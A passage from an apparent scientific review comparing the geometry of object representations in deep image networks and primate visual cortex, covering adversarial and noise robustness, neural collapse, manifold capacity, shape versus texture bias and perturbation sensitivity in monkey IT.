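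Adversarially trained networks also collapsed, though their classes stayed somewhat more spread out. Clean images and their perturbed copies gathered around the same centres. Su and colleagues also tried TRADES, another robust training method, which penalises a network when its outputs for an image and a perturbed copy differ. Networks trained this way fitted the training data equally well but collapsed much less. Tightly packed classes therefore occur in both fragile and robust networks, and training for robustness doesn't always produce them. These results are for training images, though, and new images usually spread out more.

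For each layer of the standard networks, Su and colleagues built a simple classifier that assigned an image to the class with the nearest centre. The classifiers from early layers labelled a significant share of the attacked images correctly, while those from late layers did not. In these networks, the layers that separated clean classes best were the least robust. However, the attacks targeted the network's final output, so an attack aimed at an early layer might have defeated that layer's classifier too.

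### Adversarial training and noise

Since classes of clean images look similar in fragile and robust networks, the difference may lie in how the networks represent inputs close to each image. Dapello and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50, an adversarially trained one, and two networks whose first stage was a set of filters fitted to recordings from monkey V1, followed by random noise. The noise grew with the response in one of these two, as it does in real neurons, and was Gaussian with a fixed size in the other. Both behaved similarly, so the form of the noise made little difference.

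To study class manifolds, the researchers used 50 photographs from each of 50 classes and attacked them with perturbations of up to one brightness step. The manifolds widened fastest in the standard network, more slowly in the noisy networks and slowest in the adversarially trained one. Their centres also became more correlated, and this increase was smallest in the robust networks. The circularity objection applies to these measurements.

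The exemplar manifolds are more informative. The researchers made 50 perturbed copies of each of 100 photographs, with changes of up to eight brightness steps, and measured the width of each photograph's manifold through the layers. The width stayed roughly constant in the adversarially trained network but grew in both the standard and the noisy networks. In the noisy networks, the manifolds of different photographs were also highly entangled just after the noise was added. These networks were still less fragile than the standard one, which suggests that robustness does not require small exemplar manifolds.

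Neuron-like noise protected the network against weak attacks because even a clean image produced a cloud of responses. In the standard network, a clean image always gives the same point, and points have the maximum capacity of 2. In the noisy network, repeated responses to clean images had a capacity of only 0.13 just after the noise and 0.91 in the last layer, and weak attacks hardly lowered these values. Dapello and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the responses to a clean image from the responses to attacked copies of it. The classifier failed more often when the attack was weaker.

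Overlap produces correct labels only if the later layers also learn to give the whole cloud the same label, and an experiment with speech suggests that they do. The researchers trained a network to recognise spoken words, with noise added after a stage that imitates the ear. When they switched the noise off for testing, the network was still much more robust than one trained without noise, and its exemplar manifolds resembled those of an adversarially trained network. Switching the noise back on made the network even more robust, only slightly less so than the adversarially trained one, but greatly reduced the capacity of its exemplar manifolds in the late layers.

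Two speech networks can therefore have nearly the same robustness but very different geometry around each input. The vision networks differed more in robustness, since adversarial training protected them better than noise did. Networks with similar geometry can also differ in robustness. Adding noise after an ordinary first stage gave a ResNet-50 much the same exemplar geometry as the V1-like networks, but earlier work by members of the team had found that this approach gave less protection.

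### The cost of noise

Noise also makes different classes harder to tell apart. Suppose an attack moves a response by 1 unit, and the centres of two classes are 8 units apart in the same direction. The table shows how often the best boundary misclassifies responses with added Gaussian noise (guessing would be wrong 50% of the time).

| Standard deviation of the noise | Errors in telling clean from attacked | Errors in telling the two classes apart |
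|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | Practically none |
| 1 | 31% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 45% | 16% |

Moderate noise hides much of the attack at almost no cost. Heavy noise hides it slightly better but also mixes up the classes.

Dapello and colleagues found this trade-off in a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10. As they increased the noise, clean and attacked responses became harder to separate, but the class manifolds widened, their capacity fell and clean accuracy dropped. Robustness improved only up to a point, and the speech network also did best under attack with an intermediate amount of noise. Over part of the noise range, wider manifolds went with greater robustness, so narrower manifolds are not always more robust.

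All of these results are for adversarial perturbations. Dapello and colleagues left natural corruptions for later work.

### Predicting failures from clean images

In their 2026 study of generalisation failures, Chou and colleagues asked whether the geometry of clean images can predict how well a network will do on data it has never seen. They trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10, including ResNets and VGGs, using two training algorithms and 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each. They compared the geometry of the class manifolds in the last layer before the output with the accuracy of probes on new classes from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

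Across architectures, network sizes and training algorithms, networks whose manifolds had low effective dimension and low utility did worse on the new classes. Accuracy on the original classes was a weak and inconsistent predictor, as were simple statistics such as the share of active units. Measures of neural collapse and of the network's confidence were also less reliable than the manifold measures. Participation ratio, a standard measure of dimension defined without reference to the classification task, was also a strong predictor, so part of the result doesn't depend on capacity theory.

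Lower dimension and higher utility both make manifolds easier to separate. Here, higher utility was a good sign but lower dimension was a warning sign, which is hard to reconcile with the manifold explanation. A single capacity figure combines the two measures, so it can hide which of them has changed.

Chou and colleagues tested the measures on 20 published architectures, each available with an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet. The researchers predicted that whichever set had the higher dimension and utility would do better on nine other image datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They made no prediction when the measures disagreed or differed too little between the two sets.

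Effective dimension and utility gave a prediction for 14 architectures, and it was correct in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was correct only 37% of the time. Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, were correct 62% to 76% of the time, so effective dimension and utility were not uniquely good predictors.

The advantage is smaller than these percentages suggest. The measures selected the older weights in all but one of the 14 architectures. Always choosing the older weights, without measuring geometry, would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%), only seven fewer than the measures got right. The newer weights also came from different training recipes, often with extra image alterations or with label smoothing, which trains a network to make less confident predictions. A recipe might both compress the manifolds and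 make the features less useful for new classes, without the compression causing the harm.

For robustness, the most important test is on corrupted images, because the classes stay the same. Chou and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, fog, image compression and other corruptions. Accuracy on clean images was the best predictor, although it did not always work. The geometric patterns varied from one corruption to another, and the earlier link between geometric compression and failure did not hold. The study therefore supports geometry as a guide to learning new classes, but not as a predictor of robustness to corruptions.

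### When compression goes too far

A network can compress its manifolds so much that it loses information it will need later. If a network trained to tell cats from dogs maps every cat to the same point, it separates the two classes perfectly, but no probe on that layer can tell a Siamese from a Persian. Classifying a noisy photograph doesn't require the lost information, because the network still only has to answer "cat". This could explain why compression predicted failure on new classes but not on corrupted images.

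Chou and colleagues interpret excessive compression as a sign that a network relies on a small set of specialised features. For example, a network might recognise cows partly by the grass around them and then fail when a cow is on a beach. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not identify the features and left the question of causes to future work. A higher dimension does not always help either, because untrained networks have very high-dimensional manifolds and generalise poorly. The finding therefore applies only to networks that have already learned their original task well.

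Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, changed the compression directly. They added a penalty to the training objective that keeps the points for different images apart:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\Big(\min_{i\neq n}\|\bar{z}_n-\bar{z}_i\|_2\Big)$$

Here $\bar{z}_n$ is the response to image $n$, scaled to a length of 1, and the minimum is the distance to its nearest neighbour among the $N$ images in a training batch. If that distance shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the image's term rises by about 2.3. A network can therefore no longer map a whole class to one point without incurring a penalty.

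This penalty loosened the collapse and made the features more useful for new classes. Harun and colleagues instead forced the classes to collapse in a later part of the network, which helped it detect images that belonged to none of its classes. Tightly packed classes leave empty space between them, so an unfamiliar image is more likely to stand out. Across the layers of a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, stronger collapse went with better detection of unfamiliar images (a correlation of 0.77) and worse performance on new classes (−0.60).

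The researchers changed the geometry deliberately, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of networks that were already trained. But the tests used new classes and unfamiliar images, and neither measures how well a network recognises a familiar object in a damaged photograph.

Strong compression may not be necessary for good classification either. In *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, networks trained without labels had larger manifolds, but these were better aligned with each other, which may compensate for their size.

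### Training networks for capacity

The most direct way to test the manifold explanation would be to train a network for high capacity and see whether it becomes more robust. But the full calculation of capacity is too slow for training, and training algorithms cannot use the gradient of that calculation. *Efficient Coding of Natural Images using Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations* (Yerxa, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) derives a simpler objective by assuming that the manifolds are ellipsoids.

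Their method needs no labels. It makes several altered views of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and scales the network's response to each view to a length of 1. It then averages the responses for each image and collects the averages as the columns of a matrix $C$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\|C\|_*$$

where $\|C\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. This sum is large when the averages are long and point in different directions. An average is long only if the views of an image get similar responses, so the objective makes each manifold compact and also separates it from the others.

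With two images, the sum reaches its maximum of 2 when all views of an image get the same response and the two images' responses are at right angles. If the responses to two views of each image are 60 degrees apart, each average has a length of 0.87 and the sum falls to 1.73. If both images get the same response, the sum falls to 1.41.

Networks trained in this way did have high capacity as measured with the full theory, and not only for views of single images. The class manifolds also became more compact, although the network had never seen a label. Compared with two other label-free methods, the training produced manifolds with a lower dimension but a larger radius, which the researchers could not explain. A linear probe reached 72.1% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the best competing method. The main tests covered ordinary accuracy, new datasets and the prediction of brain responses, but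 not corruptions or attacks.

In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (November 2026), Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli tested the robustness of a network they built from the early layers of AlexNet, with three stages that stand for V1, V2 and V4. Each stage learned separately from short artificial videos made by gradually moving and zooming a crop across a photograph. Later stages had to give steady responses over larger regions and longer stretches of video.

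The researchers then froze one, two or all three stages and trained the remaining layers of AlexNet to label ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they trained the same layers on top of frozen stages with random weights. The table shows accuracy on the altered images that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2021 to compare people with machines.

| Frozen stages | Trained for capacity (%) | Random weights (%) |
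|---|---|---|
| V1 | 46.1 | 43.9 |
| V1 and V2 | 48.5 | 39.5 |
| V1, V2 and V4 | 45.3 | 32.8 |

An ordinary AlexNet scored 43.4% and an adversarially trained one 39.1%. The network with two frozen stages did best, even though it was much less accurate than the ordinary AlexNet on unaltered photographs. Its errors were also the most similar to people's.

The result fits the manifold explanation, but the networks being compared differed in more than capacity. Half of the training frames had added noise, and many had altered contrast, brightness or colour. The test images also included noise and low contrast, and on the same tests, such alterations in training had accounted for the robustness of the SimCLR networks. Unlike the ordinary AlexNet, the new networks also blurred their responses slightly before reducing the resolution. Even the network with a random V1 stage was slightly more accurate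 on the altered images than the ordinary AlexNet, so a small lead over the ordinary network isn't necessarily due to higher capacity.

The random stages are a fairer comparison for the architecture, and the gap grew from 2 to 13 percentage points as more stages were frozen. But any sensible training method should easily beat random weights. A stronger control would train the same stages on the same altered frames with an objective unrelated to capacity. The study also reports no tests with adversarial attacks, and AlexNet is far smaller and older than current networks. Yerxa and colleagues note that their objective does not optimise capacity in general, because it assumes ellipsoidal manifolds.

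### How far the evidence for a cause goes

For adversarial attacks, the best intervention is manifold guidance, which made networks more robust by matching the class-level geometry of human brain responses. It avoids the circularity objection because the targets do not come from attacked images. But matching the brain's geometry may change more than the size and separation of manifolds. Shao and colleagues found, for example, that ordinary neural guidance brought the distances between individual images closer to those in the brain. Manifold guidance might likewise help by copying the brain's particular arrangement of classes rather than by making the classes compact.

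The evidence therefore suggests that some feature of brain-like geometry helps cause adversarial robustness, but it doesn't show which one. It rules out the simplest explanation, that compact and well-separated manifolds of clean images are enough. Neither the radius nor the dimension of such a manifold measures how strongly the network amplifies small changes.

The evidence that manifold geometry causes robustness is weaker for common corruptions. Geometry measured on clean images did not reliably predict robustness to them, and the main positive result from training for capacity used training images with noise and contrast changes. Geometry may still contribute to this robustness, but no experiment has yet separated its effect from that of the training images.

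## Does human visual cortex fit either explanation?

Most of the interventions so far changed networks, so whether their results explain human robustness depends on what the visual cortex does. The shape explanation would gain support if the areas that respond to objects encoded their overall shape. For the manifold explanation to hold, those areas must separate object classes better than earlier areas do, and small image changes must not move a response across a boundary between classes.

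### Texture-like responses to objects

People are very sensitive to how the features of an object are arranged, such as where a cat's ears are relative to its eyes, but hardly notice how the features of a texture are arranged. Neuroscientists widely believe that object perception relies on regions of the visual cortex that respond selectively to certain categories. If so, these regions should respond differently to a photograph of an object and a scramble that contains similar features in different places. *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (Jagadeesh and Gardner, 2022) found that their response patterns differed between categories but not between photographs and their scrambles. Networks trained on ImageNet behaved similarly.

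Rust and DiCarlo, by contrast, had found monkey IT to be more sensitive to scrambling than V4. Both results could be right, since IT could be more sensitive than V4 and still miss much of the scrambling. The studies also used different scrambling methods, and scrambled images that preserve more complex features are harder to tell from the originals. Brain scans may also fail to detect sensitivity in individual neurons.

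*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that networks predict brain responses because they share texture-like representations with human vision, and that global form does not account for the match. The paper offers this as an explanation for why networks that recognise objects more accurately do not reliably predict brain responses better, even though researchers often take good prediction as evidence that a network recognises objects as the brain does.

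Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, tested the same idea with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. They showed 57 people 200 photographs in three versions: the original, the object cut out from its background, and a synthetic texture with no recognisable object. Each image appeared 20 times, for 100 milliseconds each time. The researchers measured how well five networks predicted which images would produce similar EEG responses. The networks' responses to the textures predicted people's EEG responses to the original photographs almost as well as the networks' responses to the originals did.

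The EEG result doesn't show that the brain ignores shape. A texture made from a photograph has much the same colours and contrast as the photograph, and these may account for part of the EEG response. The experimenters also made the textures with a neural network, VGG-19, so they preserved features that networks detect. Participants only watched the images, so they had no reason to attend to shape.

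There is also evidence that texture is not what the networks and the brain have in common. If networks matched the brain because both encode texture in the same way, the networks that predict brain activity best should also capture texture in the most human-like way. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) tested this by synthesising textures from the networks' internal features, and found no connection between how well a network predicted brain activity and how human-like its encoding of texture was.

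People recognise objects using more than what networks and visual cortex have in common. A study led by the neuroscientist Biyu He compared people with more than 200 networks, and people did consistently better whenever only the silhouette identified the object. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), people could name animals and objects whose outlines the researchers had filled with small crosses, but most of the networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window bars or chain mail.

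### Shape and texture in monkey neurons

Kim, Bair and Pasupathy (2019), in *Neural coding for shape and texture in macaque area V4*, recorded from monkeys and found that single neurons can carry information about both shape and texture. The neurons formed a continuum, from those that respond mainly to the curvature of an object's boundary to those that respond mainly to texture.

*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* continues the comparison in IT, using new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. IT neurons responded reliably to both shape and texture, but a decoder read out texture more accurately. In a simulated matching task, the IT responses also grouped images by texture more than by shape, about as strongly as networks did. The researchers suggest that people's preference for shape may depend on further processing after IT.

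A matching task of this kind depends on overall distances between responses, but a linear readout does not. Suppose a change of shape moves the response by 1 unit in one direction, and a change of texture moves it by 3 units in another. Two objects with the same texture but different shapes are then 1 unit apart, while two with the same shape but different textures are 3 units apart, so the nearest match is always the one with the same texture. A linear readout can still separate the shapes with a flat boundary parallel to the texture direction, which ignores texture. A brain area can therefore look biased towards texture in a matching task and still carry the information a later area needs to choose by shape.

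Monkeys may also differ from people. In *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, macaques recognised shapes with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.89 when texture did not conflict with shape. Conflicting textures had variable effects, but accuracy fell to 0.14 for elephant shapes with the texture of a chair. If monkeys sometimes follow texture, the texture bias in their IT could match their behaviour, in which case it would not show that people's preference for shape arises after IT.

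*Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds across the Visual Hierarchy* (2026) used each neuron's responses to steer two image generators towards pictures that excited the neuron more. One generator tended to produce textures and the other objects. Neurons in V1 and V4 favoured the texture generator, while many in posterior IT responded equally well to the best images from both. The alignment with object images emerged later in the response. These IT neurons seemed to respond to local motifs found in both kinds of image rather than to whole objects. The two generators also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison does not isolate texture from object structure.

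### Where the preference for shape arises

If the ventral stream supplies a mixture of texture-like and shape-like features, something has to select among them. Jagadeesh (2022), in *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, proposes that attention and task demands select and combine features that the visual cortex has already extracted. In a rough parallel, Mummadi and colleagues roughly doubled a standard network's shape-based answers by changing only how strongly it weighted its existing features.

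Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, studied how people and networks select features when they learn something new. They invented five categories of objects, which were figures built from segments of coloured patches. Both overall shape and one other feature predicted the category. Depending on the experiment, the other feature was the colour and location of a single patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure. Twenty-five people took part in each experiment. Test images then showed the two features in agreement, in conflict or one at a time.

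In the experiments with patch location, segment colour and patch size, people relied on shape. When only the non-shape feature was present, they scored between 20% and 24%, where chance was 20%. The researchers then made shape less useful by including it in only 80% of the training images, while the other feature predicted the category every time. People still relied on shape and scored at chance without it. A ResNet-50 instead came to depend almost entirely on the more predictive feature.

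The network's behaviour changed little when it started with a shape bias. Malhotra and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, and in one version froze every layer except the last. The network still relied on the non-shape feature when that feature predicted the category better. The frozen layers came from a network with a high shape-bias score, so the features available to a system don't determine which ones it uses to make decisions. By the same logic, texture-like features in the cortex don't rule out decisions based on shape.

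People had difficulty with some of these features even without competition from shape. When the figures had no consistent shape, people reached 99% accuracy with overall colour and 52% with patch size, but stayed at chance with segment colour and patch location. The network learned all four. In a follow-up, the researchers told people which feature to look for, showed each image for three seconds instead of one, and offered a larger bonus. People still found segment colour and patch location too hard. Malhotra and colleagues think limited working memory may be responsible, since people had to remember several colours or locations and the category that went with each.

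So people may prefer shape partly because it is easy to learn and remember, which may be unrelated to robustness. This ease also weakens the comparison between people and networks, because three of the experiments set shape against features that people found difficult. The preference for shape largely disappeared when the alternative was overall colour, which is a fairer comparison. Twelve of the 25 people relied on shape and 13 on colour when both were equally predictive, and only seven relied on shape when colour was more predictive.

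A lifetime of seeing objects may still explain why adults favoured shape elsewhere. Under the linear-classifier rule, each feature's weight depends on how reliable it has been, and people may have settled their weights in childhood. An hour with artificial figures would then do little to change them. The frozen network shows that a newly trained output layer has no such settled weights, whatever the features beneath it have learned. A person and a network can therefore have equal shape-bias scores for different reasons, and may stop agreeing when the images change.

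### Wider separation or smaller manifolds?

The human evidence for the manifold explanation comes mostly from brain scans. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris used scans of eight people to study why a classifier trained on five examples per class works better on brain responses from some visual areas than from others. The few-shot signal-to-noise ratio accurately predicted the classifier's errors. Across areas, the ratio rose with the distance between manifold centres (a correlation of 0.48) and tended to fall as dimension rose (−0.25). Distance was also the only property that could explain why brain responses supported better classification than raw pixels.

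Larger distances in the few-shot theory are compatible with the finding by Shao and colleagues that manifolds shrink along the human ventral stream, because those distances are relative to the manifold's radius. If two centres are 10 units apart and each manifold has a radius of 5, the relative distance is 2. Moving the centres to 12.5 units apart raises it to 2.5, and so does shrinking the radius to 4 without moving the centres. Larger relative distances and shrinking manifolds can therefore describe the same change.

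The studies differ more on where the improvement happens. St-Yves and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio rose mostly between the pixels and the first few areas, V1 to V3, and then barely changed. In the higher areas, distance and dimension still varied a lot, but in opposite directions, so their effects cancelled. Shao and colleagues found that the classes kept getting easier to separate in later areas.

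Both groups analysed scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, so the scanner is unlikely to explain why their results differ, but the choice of measure might. The table applies the formulas for few-shot learning and capacity to invented values for two areas. It assumes that class centres are at right angles to each other as seen from the origin, and treats dimension as the same quantity in both theories, which is only roughly true.

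| | Earlier area | Later area |
|---|---|---|
| Squared relative distance between centres | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Dimension | 40 | 10 |
| Few-shot error, five examples per class | 8% | 8% |
| Manifolds that 2,000 units can separate | 53 | 214 |

The few-shot measure is unchanged, but capacity has quadrupled. St-Yves and colleagues point out that increasing distance while reducing dimension tends to raise capacity. A ratio that stops improving after V3 cannot explain why networks guided by later areas withstood attacks better than those guided by V1 or V2, but capacity might.

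Measured dimension may also depend on the recording method. In human fMRI scans, St-Yves and colleagues found that no concept manifold had a dimension above 30, and that the average was about 4 in some areas. They expect fMRI to underestimate dimension because each voxel pools many neurons. Ben Sorscher and his co-authors, who developed the few-shot theory, had found that dimension was lower in recordings from monkey V4 neurons than in a computer model of V1, then rose from V4 to IT. The human scans showed no such rise. The two studies differ in species, choice of areas and recording method, and any of these could explain the different results.

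Even the definition of dimension can hide most of a representation. The few-shot theory uses the participation ratio,

$$D = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along axis $i$. If 1,000 axes have variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1000, $D$ is only about 34. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* reports a gradual decline of this general kind, a power law, in the human ventral stream. The many weak directions hardly affect $D$, but they could still carry information about an image.

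### A classifier or a store of features

The manifold explanation treats the ventral stream as something close to a classifier, which gradually discards information that does not help to name the object. In *Model manifold analysis suggests the human visual brain is less like an optimal classifier*, Conwell and Bonner (2025) compared this view with an alternative. They computed 12 geometric measures for 117 networks and checked which ones predicted how well a network matched human responses in the occipitotemporal cortex, which includes the higher ventral areas. The few-shot signal-to-noise ratio was the best predictor, ahead of both manifold capacity and the network's recognition accuracy. This held for different image sets and for networks trained with or without labels.

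They conclude that the ventral stream provides a vocabulary of features for recognition, and that recognition itself happens elsewhere. The conference abstract *Geometric properties of object manifolds in neural network models of visual cortex* reports consistent evidence. In the networks that best predicted human responses to scenes, the class manifolds were well separated but still had many dimensions, which preserves differences between individual images.

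Josh Wilson described more direct evidence in a talk abstract. His group used an image generator to make series of pictures in which one object gradually turns into another. People sorted the pictures into categories and judged how different they looked. Responses at every stage of the human ventral stream followed the judgements of appearance more closely than the category choices. If the stream were mainly a classifier, one would expect its later stages to show a sharp break at the category boundary.

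A store of features can still contain separable manifolds. A later area could use one flat boundary to pick out cats and another to pick out Siamese cats, as long as the visual stream had preserved the difference between Siamese and other cats. This view does challenge the idea that the cortex makes each class as compact as possible, but work on neural collapse had already shown that compactness alone doesn't make a network robust.

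Conwell and Bonner's evidence is indirect, however, because it concerns the geometry of networks that predict the cortex, not of the cortex itself. Researchers normally predict brain responses by fitting weighted sums of a network's features, so a network with many varied features can predict them better even if the brain uses only some of those features. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) also found that, in a widely used set of monkey IT recordings, a good part of the networks' prediction scores came from the image backgrounds rather than the objects.

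Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested whether networks have features that IT doesn't use by predicting network features from neural responses, as well as the reverse. Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente* (2026) reports that they recorded from 288 IT sites in two monkeys viewing 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. The networks predicted the neural responses fairly well, but the neural responses failed to predict many of the networks' features. Each monkey's responses predicted the other's, so the method can detect a genuine match. Larger networks, and networks optimised for a single task, tended to predict the neural responses better, but their own features tended to be harder to predict from those responses. The high dimension of the best-matching networks may therefore be weak evidence of the cortex's dimension.

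### Separate directions for separate properties

An area can also make objects easier to recognise without shrinking their manifolds at all. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, distinguish between discarding information about a property such as pose, which they call invariance, and moving it into directions that don't interfere with identity, which they call factorisation. The amount of factorisation is

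$$F = 1 - \frac{V_{\text{shared}}}{V_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{total}}$ is the variance of the responses when only the pose changes, and $V_{\text{shared}}$ is the part of that variance that lies in directions used by other properties. If turning a cat produces a variance of 10, and 2 of that lies along directions that distinguish cats from dogs, $F$ is 0.8. Moving half of the shared part into other directions raises $F$ to 0.9. The cat's manifold is as large as before, but less of its spread lies along the directions that separate cats from dogs. This form of disentanglement is weaker than the machine-learning sense, because each property needs its own directions but not its own neurons.

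In monkeys, both factorisation and invariance increased from V4 to IT. To separate their effects, Lindsey and Issa rotated the recorded class averages so that identity and other properties shared more directions. The rotation left invariance unchanged, but a decoder became much worse at identifying objects. Networks with more factorised representations also tended to match neural and behavioural data better across 12 datasets from monkeys and people. Networks with more invariance to pose and viewpoint did not consistently match the data better.

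This fits a store of features better than a system that collapses each class. It also suggests how the cortex could tolerate some image changes, since a response can move any distance parallel to a boundary without crossing it. But the experiments covered properties such as position, pose, background and lighting, and did not test noise or adversarial perturbations.

The human scan results seem to conflict with Lindsey and Issa's findings too. St-Yves and colleagues found that the directions in which a class varies overlap with the directions that separate classes more in the brain than in the pixels. But Lindsey and Issa used images of the same objects in different poses on different backgrounds, while each class in the human study contained many different objects in natural scenes. Variation within a class in the human study therefore includes differences between dog breeds, which rotating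 a single dog would not produce.

### Small perturbations in monkey IT

None of these measurements shows how far a small, deliberately chosen perturbation moves a neural response. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured this directly in monkey IT. Finding such perturbations normally requires full knowledge of the system, which nobody has for a brain, so the researchers attacked a network trained to imitate the recorded neurons. They showed the resulting images to the monkey, retrained the network on the new responses and repeated the process over six days.

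Their measure of sensitivity for recording site $i$ is

$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\Big\langle \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\big| \Big\rangle$$

This is the largest change in the response $r_i$ that a perturbation $\delta$ can cause, averaged over images $x$ and divided by $\sigma_i$, the normal spread of the site's responses to different photographs. The size limit $\varepsilon$ applies here to the whole image, not to each pixel. Turning one black pixel white is a perturbation of size 1.73. With $\varepsilon = 2.5$, a perturbation spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each colour value by less than two brightness steps.

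The 21 IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, as one would expect if primate vision is robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true difference from those two networks may be larger, because the attacks on the monkey used an imperfect model and so give only a lower bound on the sites' sensitivity. The attacks were still improving, with the effect of the smallest perturbations growing by a factor of 2.7 between the second and the sixth day.

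At an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.5, a perturbation could make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred. At an $\varepsilon$ of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, well above the 216 for the most preferred categories. People could hardly see the smallest perturbations. When asked whether a clean image and a copy perturbed at an $\varepsilon$ of 1 were identical, they were right 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

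Shao and colleagues infer from their guided networks that human vision has smoother boundaries and better-separated manifolds than artificial networks, though they don't claim that it is immune to attack. The monkey recordings support this inference only when primate vision is compared with standard networks. Guo and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile sensitive neurons with robust perception. Either primate recognition is less robust than people assume, or the errors are corrected by the whole population of neurons or by an area after IT.

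The population could plausibly correct for these attacks because each one targeted a single site. Suppose a readout averages 100 sites. An attack that moves only one of them by 3 standard deviations moves the average by only 0.03. But an attack on the readout might move all 100 sites by 0.3 in the same direction, which would move the average by 0.3, ten times as far. Sensitivity at single sites doesn't show which case better describes the boundaries that the brain uses.

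Random variability protected Dapello and colleagues' networks against weak attacks, and it might hide the smallest shifts in the same way. It is less likely to do so at an $\varepsilon$ of 2.5, where the shift at a single site is as large as the difference between the site's responses to the categories that activate it most and least.
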